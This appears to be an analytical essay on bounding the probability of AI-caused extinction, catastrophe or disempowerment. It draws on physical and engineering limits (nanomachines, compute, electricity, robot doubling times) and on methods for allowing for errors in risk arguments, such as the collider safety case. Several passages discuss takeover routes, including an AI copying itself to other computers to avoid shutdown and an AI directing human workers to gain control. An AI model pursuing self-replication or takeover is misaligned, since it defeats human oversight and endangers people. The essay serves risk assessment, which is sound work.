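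P(extinction) = P(a direct attack succeeds) + P(AI takes control first) × P(extinction afterwards)

Suppose that physical limits reduce the chance of a successful direct attack to 0.01%. If there is also a 5% chance that AI takes control first, and a 20% chance of extinction after that, the total chance of extinction is 1.01%. Reducing the 0.01% to zero would only lower the total to 1%.

People who study takeovers disagree about the 20%. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a large fraction of humanity to die but thinks extinction is unlikely. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. He doubts that people would passively die as a side effect of explosive industrial growth, because they would fight back unless they lost all their power almost at once.

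The AI researcher David Krueger describes such a side effect in ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*. Humans have driven many species extinct by changing their environment, and an AI that changed the Earth even more could make it uninhabitable for people. RAND concluded that extinction was not plausible unless somebody intended it, but that conclusion covers only its three scenarios, and industrial growth that people cannot stop was not one of them. Levin's point about resistance is also weaker if people lose power slowly, because they might never have a clear moment to fight back. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expects that such a gradual loss could happen.

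RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, reject the idea that a superintelligent AI would be nearly omnipotent, since computation, information theory and physics would still constrain it. Those constraints certainly exist, but the same laws of physics did not stop humans from displacing other animals. A limit protects people only if it keeps an AI below the capability a takeover requires. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* notes that defenders who could stop a superintelligence whenever it tried to do harm would also be safe from people who misused one. Yet Vermeer (2025) considered three drastic emergency measures in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, and according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), he found none of them reliable.

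### Self-replicating machines

Nuclear weapons and deadly pathogens already exist. Some people who expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone have suggested that it would instead use nanotechnology, but it is disputed whether the necessary machines are possible. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler warned that self-copying microscopic machines might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. This became known as the "gray goo" problem.

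Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, calculated how quickly such machines could consume all life on Earth. He first assumed unlimited growth. If a population multiplies by e (about 2.72) in each replication time, it grows from one machine to a mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in about 76 replication times, or roughly two hours at 100 seconds each.

Other limits would slow self-replicating machines down. If they drifted on the wind from a single place, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, though this limit nearly disappears if they start in many places. The designs proposed at the time also needed far more sulphur than living things contain, which could make replication up to 41 times slower.

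Waste heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules. Converting the whole biosphere, about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, would then release 5 × 10²³ joules. A planet 4°C warmer than normal radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the sun, so it would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months, to radiate that heat. Faster machines would warm the planet more, which would make them easier to detect.

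The 20-month estimate depends on how efficient the machines are. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, and at that efficiency the process could finish in about 14 hours with the same warming. Freitas knew of no design that came close, so his longer estimate is reasonable for the machines he could foresee, but physics alone does not guarantee it.

Even 20 months would help only if people were watching and had a defence ready. Freitas believed early detection was possible in every scenario he examined, but one scenario left little time to respond. If airborne machines multiplied until they blocked the sun, sunlight would go from a 1% loss to complete darkness in only about three and a half hours. More sensitive dust monitors could give an earlier warning, but defenders would still need their own nanomachines ready. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a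 2004 book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort. It also notes that the computer scientist Bill Joy, a critic of nanotechnology, objected to the proposed defence.

A more basic dispute was whether anyone could build the machines at all. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that mechanical "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to put individual atoms where a designer wanted them. Drexler replied that his designs did not need such fingers, and that living cells already contain molecular machines that build other molecules. Freitas thought that machines able to consume the biosphere would take a long, deliberate effort to build and were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

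An analyst should keep this uncertainty separate from the limits on speed. Freitas's calculation bears only on the chance that the machines would kill everyone if somebody built them. If two people both put that chance at 5%, but one thinks the machines have a 1% chance of being built and the other thinks 50%, their estimates for the whole route will be 0.05% and 2.5%. To resolve that disagreement, they would have to settle the open questions about the chemistry and how much a very capable AI could shorten the design work, which more precise heat calculations would not help them do.

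*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a May 2000 mailing list reply to Freitas, argues instead that nanotechnology would give armies better fighter jets and huge numbers of cheap nuclear weapons long before they could use machines like these. Freitas could therefore be right in every detail without having shown that nanotechnology can be developed safely. He had calculated a limit on one use of it, and other uses might kill a great many people first.

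### Extinction, catastrophe and disempowerment

Physical limits matter most for extinction because it requires killing the people who are hardest to reach. A disease that infected half of humanity and killed a fifth of those infected would meet the 10% threshold for a catastrophe even if it missed every island and remote village. To cause extinction, it would have to reach nearly all of them. The obstacles that RAND describes therefore matter much less for the other outcomes.

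| Obstacle | Extinction | Catastrophe | Disempowerment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Too few warheads to reach everyone | Blocks this route by itself | Little help, since cities are enough | Little help, since a threat may be enough |
| Communities isolate themselves | The main obstacle for pathogens | Little help, since most people live elsewhere | Little help, unless the communities can retake control |
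| AI needs human maintainers | A serious obstacle until robots replace them | A smaller one, since most could survive | Little help if they keep working under its control |

A limit on extinction can also leave the probability of a catastrophe unchanged. *Extinction Attacks*, an essay on a personal blog, points out that people might detect an attempt to kill everyone at many steps, and that nobody could properly rehearse one. But a pathogen meant to kill billions might instead kill 900 million, in which case the attacker would have failed and the catastrophe question would still resolve as yes.

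If the death rate in Rotterdam applied to the whole world, a takeover would kill about a million people, far too few to count as a catastrophe. It could kill even fewer, because people might hand over control without a fight. The physical limits that matter for disempowerment are those on computing power, electricity and robots, which affect how fast an AI could gain power.

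## Engineering limits on how fast AI could gain power

Limits on speed matter because the questions have deadlines. Suppose that an AI could take control only after some resource, such as computing power or robots, had grown by a factor of F. If the resource doubles every d years, then:

time needed = d × log₂ F

For a takeover by this route, the growth has to start early enough to finish by the deadline. If it takes six years and the deadline is the end of 2040, the probability of such a takeover can't exceed the probability that the growth starts by the end of 2034.

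If several resources have to grow, the total delay depends on whether they can grow at the same time. Suppose the data centres take two years to build and the robots take six. The total delay is eight years if the AI needs the data centres to design the robots, and six if companies can build both at once.

### Computing power and electricity

AI companies need computing power, or compute, both to train a system and to run it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest data centre in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By May 2026 the largest had the computing power of about 760,000, which means the record doubled roughly every seven months. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months, according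 to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Growth in AI computing power may be slowing. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since then. The largest site it lists for January 2028 would have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s, compared with 1.1 million for the site it expected to be the largest in July 2026. At that rate, the computing power of the largest site would double every ten months instead of every seven. But companies have built the largest sites in under two years, so the list may not yet include every site that will be running in 2028.

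AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. Epoch AI compares this with New York State's peak demand, which is about 31 gigawatts. Drawing 31 gigawatts for a year would use about 270 terawatt-hours, or 1% of the world's electricity. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% in 2024, according to Brookings. If AI's total demand doubled every ten months, it would equal today's entire electricity supply in about five and a half years. Growth at that rate therefore has to end by the early 2030s, unless the world builds power stations at an unprecedented speed.

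Power shortages could come sooner in some places. Data centres may account for about 9% of the growth in electricity demand worldwide but as much as half of it in the United States, as Ritchie notes in *How much electricity does AI consume?* Companies that can't get power there could build elsewhere, with some delay.

Epoch AI has called power "a key constraint" for AI data centres. It considers money less likely to be the immediate obstacle, based on how Anthropic has financed its expansion. But it found that capital spending by five of the largest cloud companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computing infrastructure had already reached 1.4% of US GDP, twice its earlier share, and after about six more doublings it would equal the whole of GDP.

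Public opposition is another possible limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of at least 20 American data centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local resistance. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, but that is only the cost of between two and three sites with the power of 700,000 H100s, at about $35 billion each.

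Even a halt to the growth of compute would mainly delay AI progress, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in training compute, this increases "effective compute" fifteenfold each year. If a dangerous system needed 1,000 times the effective compute of today's systems, developers would get there in about 2.6 years at the current pace, or 6.3 years if training compute stopped growing tomorrow.

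That assumes algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without bigger computers. Some of the research Cunningham and colleagues review suggests they wouldn't, since many of the improvements found so far work best at large scale. In that case, the delay could be much longer than four years.

The number of AI copies the world can run is also growing faster than compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. An analyst who converts a power shortage directly into a maximum number of AI workers will therefore set the maximum too low.

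### Experiments and hardware in AI research

AI systems already help to develop their successors, and this could shorten all of these times. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition for this is a product of three terms:

return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

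The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both are assumed to triple every year, so the return is 1. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The last term, the number of index points gained by making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, appears to be about 6.5 based on the data. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research more than about 15% more productive.

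Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. It comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, over a period in which the company's models gained about 16 points. They think the engineers very likely overestimated the gain in productivity. At 9%, the product of the three terms is about 0.56, so the feedback speeds up progress but isn't self-sustaining. Each gain leads to another 0.56 times as large, and the total is eventually about 2.3 times the original gain.

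The 9% is an average over 16 points, so the gap between it and the 15% threshold is not a reliable safety margin. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent figure would be 19% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. One cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when later stages of training are included. With everything else unchanged, this would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the feedback would already be self-sustaining. But research inputs may also have grown faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.

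The case for a bottleneck is that AI can speed up only some of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI made one of them free, the total cost would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

Experiments could be a bottleneck of this kind. By one estimate, about 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of its products. A million AI researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments. They might compensate by choosing better experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues cite only one attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, and it was inconclusive. Good training data may also be scarce.

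*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) likens an AI research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several prominent researchers have complained that such agents take only the low-hanging fruit. A test by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, is consistent with this. The test used a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had produced a 33-fold speedup. According to The Decoder, METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions. Human work was also expensive, at $2,500 for each 1% gain by METR's very uncertain estimate.

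80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives these obstacles less weight. It argues that if digital workers did the research, there is a good chance that doubling research effort, with the number of chips held constant, would at least double the quality of the algorithms. If so, each doubling of the digital workforce would make the next one possible, until some other limit intervened. Cunningham and colleagues assume a return of 1, which is right at the threshold for this feedback loop.

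In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who did the calculation wrote that they did not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. An analyst should therefore give some weight to both a bottleneck and a long acceleration. Extrapolating from past progress alone in effect gives a self-sustaining acceleration a probability of zero.

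### Dependence on people

However clever an AI is, it depends on people to make its chips, maintain the buildings that house them, and repair the grid that powers them. Five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a fairly small number of people could shut down most of it if they agreed to.

An AI that wanted to avoid being shut down might try to copy itself to other computers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested some of the skills this would take, simulating outside services where possible. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers the five best-performing models of the third quarter of that year. Several of the skills were improving, but only in controlled, simplified environments. AISI tested the skills separately, and says that a model missing even one of them probably can't replicate, and that a model with all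 of them might still fail to combine them. AI has improved a lot since those tests, so those models' failures are weak evidence about today's systems. An AI that did copy itself would gain only the use of existing hardware, which people would still have to keep running.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks the dependence on human labour would end fairly soon after AI could do all human cognitive work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests to him that the hardware is good enough and that control has been the missing part.

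Binder then used US government data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast an economy without human workers could copy itself. It could double its output roughly once a year, or in well under two years including construction delays. Today, most output is consumed rather than used to build more factories, because there would be nobody to staff them. The calculation assumes no new technology beyond the AI itself, and Binder considers it conservative because 2017 production methods were designed around people.

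The transition would be slower at first because there are few autonomous robots today and the machine tools needed to build more are scarce. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers, because those freed from the other 19 tasks could move to the remaining one. This works only if they can learn the job and are willing to do it.

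Regulation and slow adoption don't change his view much. He expects some country to allow the robots, because a country that banned them would fall behind one that didn't. He calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. Ignoring that delay is reasonable in a forecast to 2100, but it could greatly change a forecast to 2035.

The main weakness of the argument is its assumption that AI-controlled robots could do work such as rewiring an old building or repairing a chip-making machine that has failed in an unfamiliar way. The 2017 data show how much steel and electricity a factory needs, but not whether robots could do this work. Binder's result is an estimate of how long the expansion would take once they can, and the analyst needs a separate estimate of when that will be.

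### A thousandfold more robots

Suppose an AI would need ten million robots to run mines, power stations and chip factories without people, and 10,000 suitable robots exist when the expansion begins. The number of robots has to grow a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

| Doubling time | Assumption | Time for ten doublings | Latest start to finish by the end of 2040 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
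| 5 weeks | Very fast replication | About 1 year | January 2040 |
| 1 year | Binder's estimate, with everything reinvested | 10 years | End of 2030 |
| 20 months | Binder's estimate, with half reinvested | Nearly 17 years | Spring 2024 |

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 15% chance that AI able to direct this expansion will exist by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance that it will exist by January 2040. If robots double every year, the chance of having ten million by the end of 2040 is at most 15%. If they double every five weeks, it is at most 50%. If the analyst considers the two speeds equally likely, the upper bound is 32.5%. If the analyst gives the faster speed a 10% chance, the bound is 18.5%. The probability of a takeover by this route must be lower, because a takeover requires more than having enough robots.

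The bound depends heavily on the doubling time, which in turn depends mainly on how much the machines must produce to copy themselves and how much of their output goes into doing so. Leaving out wear and construction delays, a simple approximation is:

doubling time ≈ 0.69 × K / s

K is the time the machines would need to produce a full copy of themselves, including their factories, mines and power stations, and s is the share of output reinvested. If all output is reinvested, doubling every year requires a K of about 17 months, and doubling every five weeks requires a K of about seven weeks.

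An estimate that leaves out most of K can easily produce a figure like five weeks. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. If its owner kept spending the earnings on more robots, their number would double every six weeks. But each new robot also needs machinery, materials and electricity. How fast Binder's automated economy can double depends mostly on its heavier parts. Robots and computer chips are such a small fraction of what it produces that even a tenfold increase in their cost would hardly slow its growth.

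At first, however, the number of robots could grow much faster than the economy, because existing factories and human workers could build them, as they build cars. Binder expects production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years. An analyst who applies the yearly doubling from the start might therefore estimate ten years for something that takes three or four.

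In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of Forethought, an institute in Oxford, discuss the case for much faster growth, with doubling times of a week, and the limits that natural resources would set. They describe three phases: AI directs human workers, then machines replicate on their own, and finally manufacturers build with atomic precision. The last phase would need the kind of nanotechnology that Drexler and Smalley disagreed about, so a weekly doubling needs a separate probability from that of Binder's more ordinary factories.

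### Delays and ways around them

These limits matter much less for distant deadlines. Even if the number of robots took two years to double, an expansion that began in 2080 would be finished by 2100. Any delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2100 only to the extent that people use the extra time to notice the danger, improve safeguards or decide to stop, and an estimate should account for how likely they are to do so.

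An AI might also need no growth. If it gained control of existing computers, factories and power stations, F would be 1 and the time needed would be zero. In the first of Forethought's phases, people still do the physical work. An AI that ran large companies, or whose advice a government routinely followed, could have people make its chips and repair its power lines for ordinary wages. Proof that no robot workforce could be ready before 2050 would not lower the probability of this kind of takeover. Such an AI would still be vulnerable to the people who worked for it if enough of them realised what was happening and were willing to stop working.

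## Allowing for errors in the argument itself

A calculation based on physical or engineering limits can give a very small probability, but the calculation may be wrong. Freitas's limit on nanomachines, for example, depends on how efficient they are.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then:

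P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The calculation gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose it comes to one in a million. The analyst is 99% confident that the argument is sound and thinks the risk would be 1% if it were not. The total is 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in 10,000. That is a hundred times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

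The table keeps the same 99% and 1% and changes only the calculated figure.

| Calculated probability | After allowing for error |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 9.91% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 0.109% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0101% |
| Impossible | 0.01% |

The correction hardly matters for a calculated risk of 10%, but it makes up nearly the whole estimate when the calculated risk is tiny. Ord and colleagues argue that allowing for an unknown flaw raises a figure close to zero, even though the flaw could mean that the true risk is lower, because practically any other value is higher. For the same reason, the allowance lowers a figure close to 100%.

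### How often arguments fail

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. All three have to be good enough for the purpose, so P(A) is roughly the product of three probabilities. If each is 99%, P(A) is about 97%.

Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which keeps the Earth warm. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a bad model. They left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

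There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at related fields. One study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Ord and colleagues conclude that the chance of a serious flaw in an argument is often above one in 1,000.

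These rates measure different things, and most rounding errors would not mean that the experiment is dangerous. An analyst who counts every slip as a failure of the argument should therefore use a low P(X|not A). If she counts only flaws that undermine the conclusion, P(not A) will be smaller and P(X|not A) larger. Combining the error rate for slips with the danger from fundamental flaws would overstate the total probability of X.

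### The collider case

Particle physics provides what is probably the best-supported physical bound on a man-made global catastrophe. In the late 1990s, some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a new accelerator on Long Island, might destroy the Earth. The physicists who wrote *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered three possibilities:

- a tiny black hole that swallows the planet
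- a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself
- vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light

They saw no reason to delay the machine. People later raised the same fears about the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva.

The main argument for the LHC's safety is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, some with more energy than any accelerator can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) calculates that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays have struck the Earth with at least the energy of an LHC collision. The collider's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions over their planned lifetime,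 so the Earth has already undergone the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is a billion for the Sun and about 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible universe.

One difference between the two kinds of collision weakens this argument. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, whereas two beams that collide head-on can create something slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore relied on further arguments about black holes. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate almost at once, though nobody had observed this when the report appeared. If they didn't evaporate, most would carry an electric charge, and the Earth would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, with no visible harm. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even uncharged ones.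 Black holes that could consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed those stars long ago, yet astronomers still see such stars.

Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails. Arguments that share assumptions usually add less protection than independent ones, but one connection between these arguments helps. A black hole would lose its charge by a process much like the one that makes it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, the black hole would probably stay charged and the second argument would apply.

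Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) also pointed out, in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, that survivorship bias (the "anthropic shadow") weakens any argument from the Earth's own survival. For black holes and strangelets, they could look at other objects instead. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole, and astronomers see many stars more than 10 billion years old.

Vacuum decay needed a different argument, since it would reach observers at the same moment as any sign of it. If it strikes at random, once every τ years on average, a region of space survives for t years with probability e^(−t/τ). If τ were small, nearly all observers would live on planets that formed early, because few regions would last long enough to produce later ones. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and if τ were 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in 1,000 would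 live on a planet that formed so late. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore put the rate of such catastrophes below one in a billion years, with 99.9% confidence. The RHIC physicists had estimated that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so the risk from accelerators is below one in 10¹² a year.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, claimed that this correction contained a fundamental error. He withdrew his paper within days, and Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes in their first version. By then RHIC had been running for five years, and the argument for its safety had ignored survivorship bias.

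Earlier safety arguments had fared worse. The law professor Johnson (2009), in *The Black Hole Case*, recounts that the 1999 review dismissed any accelerator able to make a dangerous black hole as "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. That conclusion assumed three dimensions of space, but physicists soon proposed theories with extra dimensions in which the LHC might make black holes. Also in 1999, CERN theorists wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years. A Cambridge physicist later found mathematical errors in both the review and the CERN paper that understated the risk. Johnson sees a pattern of "retreat and refortification", in which physicists quietly dropped one argument and defended the next with the same certainty.

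That pattern is evidence that the physicists' confidence was a poor guide to P(A), though not that the colliders were dangerous, and the later arguments were better. The CERN theorists had calculated a risk below two in a billion per year, using about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the 2008 safety review, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A calculated figure that small adds practically nothing to the total.

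Ord and colleagues asked how safe the LHC would have to be if society accepted no more than 1,000 expected deaths from it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of a disaster that killed everyone could not exceed about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

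They were right to ask for that argument, but it may not be hard to supply. A mistake in the calculations about white dwarfs would not by itself cause a catastrophe. The collider would still have to produce black holes, which is impossible under standard general relativity, and the black holes would have to be stable and grow quickly.

### Bounds on AI

Bounds on AI risk have much weaker support. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their bounds don't generally cover disasters that only a new technology makes possible. Colliders are an exception because nature produces the same collisions, but no natural process has ever tested superhuman AI.

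The theories are also less reliable for AI than for the collider. Physicists can calculate how a charged particle slows down in rock, but nobody has a comparable theory of what a very capable AI could persuade people to do. The list of dangers for the collider came from decades of work on which particles could exist, whereas the RAND study examined three routes to extinction and reached no conclusion about one of them. Unlike a black hole, an AI might also search for whatever the analyst overlooked.

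For such an argument, a 10% chance of a serious flaw seems more reasonable than 0.1%. Suppose an analyst calculates that AI has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction by 2100, and puts the risk at 2% if the argument fails. With a 10% chance of failure, the total risk is about 0.2%, and the calculated part accounts for less than one two-hundredth of it. Refining the calculation would barely change the total. She could lower it much more by having someone else check the assumptions or by finding a second argument that doesn't depend on them.

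### The opposite error

An allowance for unknown flaws can also make a risk impossible to dismiss. If an analyst always assumes a 10% chance that a reassuring argument fails, and a 10% risk if it does, every feared outcome will have a probability of at least 1%. Nobody can hold this view consistently, because there are more than 100 mutually exclusive ways the world could end next year, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%.

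Ord and colleagues consider a similar complaint, that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They answer that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer is less helpful for AI, because people have proposed specific ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and do not regard building it and not building it as equally dangerous.

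In December 2025 the philosopher David Thorstad criticised what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit in arguments for longtermism, the view that influencing the distant future is one of the most important things people can do. Some longtermists rely on the "time of perils" hypothesis. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that existential risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, will fall to a tiny fraction of that within a few centuries, and will stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad thinks this is implausible and poorly supported. He says that some defenders, instead of offering evidence, give the hypothesis a "nontrivial" probability such as 1% and rely on the enormous number of future lives to make the case for longtermism.

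He objects that anyone could use the same gambit to defend far-fetched claims. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he might well give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most detailed claims about the distant future must have very low probabilities, because they contradict one another. Using the gambit repeatedly also makes an argument much less likely to hold. If an argument needs five independent claims, each with a 1% probability, the chance that all five are true is one in 10 billion.

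He criticised, among others, the philosopher Richard Chappell, whose *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) had drawn on Ord and colleagues to argue that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. Suppose a model that deserves 99% confidence implies that a policy will save 1,000 lives, and a model that deserves 1% implies that it will save 10 million. The expected number of lives saved is 990 + 100,000, so the less credible model accounts for over 99% of the total. Showing that this model is probably false would therefore not show that the policy is unimportant.

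Chappell replied that Thorstad had misread him. He said that his numbers were only illustrations, and that he was criticising an earlier paper in which Thorstad had seemed to treat "probably false" as enough to dismiss the time of perils hypothesis. He added that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible, so nobody can treat their own prior as the default and demand that everyone else supply the evidence. Thorstad answered that philosophers already understand expected value and that the real disagreement is about the probabilities.

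Chappell is right that a small probability can matter a great deal and that "unlikely" is not the same as "negligible". But this doesn't establish the 1%. His original essay allows people to assign a vanishingly low probability when they think it warranted, as he does himself in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises an astronomical reward in return for money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* dismisses the comparison between AI and Pascal's mugging because the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply is good only if evidence supports those probabilities. If they consist mostly of an allowance for unknown flaws, the reply assumes what is in dispute.

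Giving every option some weight can contradict evidence that the person choosing the weights doesn't have, even though it seems modest. A commenter in the discussion between Thorstad and Chappell gave an example. If 60% of seven-year-olds say that gravity weakens with distance to the power of 2, 20% say 20 and 20% say 200, the weighted average is 45.2. Even if the two wrong answers get only 3.3% each, the average is still about 9, and with that exponent planets would not orbit the Sun as they do.

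### Choosing the risk if the argument fails

P(X|not A) should be the analyst's estimate from all her evidence other than the failed argument. If that argument was about physical limits, she can use comparison cases and precursor events. She should not use the fear that led her to examine the risk, unless she can say what it was based on.

It helps to list the specific ways an argument could fail. Suppose an analyst argues that AI cannot take control by 2040 because it would need millions of robots that nobody could build in time. She might consider three ways she could be wrong and, for simplicity, treat them as mutually exclusive.

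| Failure | Chance of this failure | Takeover by 2040 if so | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A minor slip in the arithmetic | 2% | 0.01% | 0.0002% |
| Robots multiply much faster than she assumed | 10% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| AI can have people do the physical work | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Total | 32% | – | 0.25% |

The argument has a 32% chance of failing, and the average risk if it does is about 0.8%. If she had started with a guess of 5% and used it for every failure, the total would have been 1.6%, more than six times as high. The figures in the table are also judgements, but other people can challenge them one at a time. She should add a row for failures she hasn't thought of. She can base its chance on how often similar arguments have failed and its risk on her comparison cases, so that the row doesn't just restore her first guess.

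She can then apply the same allowance to dangers she doesn't fear. If her reasoning would also give a new particle collider a 1% chance of causing disaster, she should either accept that figure or explain what makes AI different. She can legitimately cite the lack of any natural experiment for AI, but not the vividness of the scenario. She should also add up her allowances, because ten independent routes to catastrophe at 1% each imply a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe before she has presented evidence for any of them.

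The allowance should change with new evidence. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, testing the theory's predictions about smaller and more common disasters, and setting a team that tries to demonstrate the danger against one that tries to assess it objectively. If a second argument against takeover has a 25% chance of failing, independently of the first, the chance that both fail is 8%, compared with 32% for the first alone. If the risks after failure stay the same, the total risk falls from 0.25% to about 0.06%. The drop may be smaller, because a danger that escaped both arguments could be more serious than one that escaped only the first.

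## What evidence would justify a high estimate

An allowance for unknown flaws can keep an estimate from getting too close to zero, but it can't support an estimate of 50%, which requires evidence. By Bayes' rule, the combined likelihood ratio of all the evidence must equal the final odds divided by the starting odds.

Freitas-Groff's averages for the probability of extinction by AGI range from 0.03% to 4%. The table shows the likelihood ratio that evidence would need to raise a probability in that range to a high estimate.

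| Starting probability | To reach 10% | To reach 50% | To reach 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03% | 370 | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 890 |
| 4% | 2.7 | 24 | 220 |

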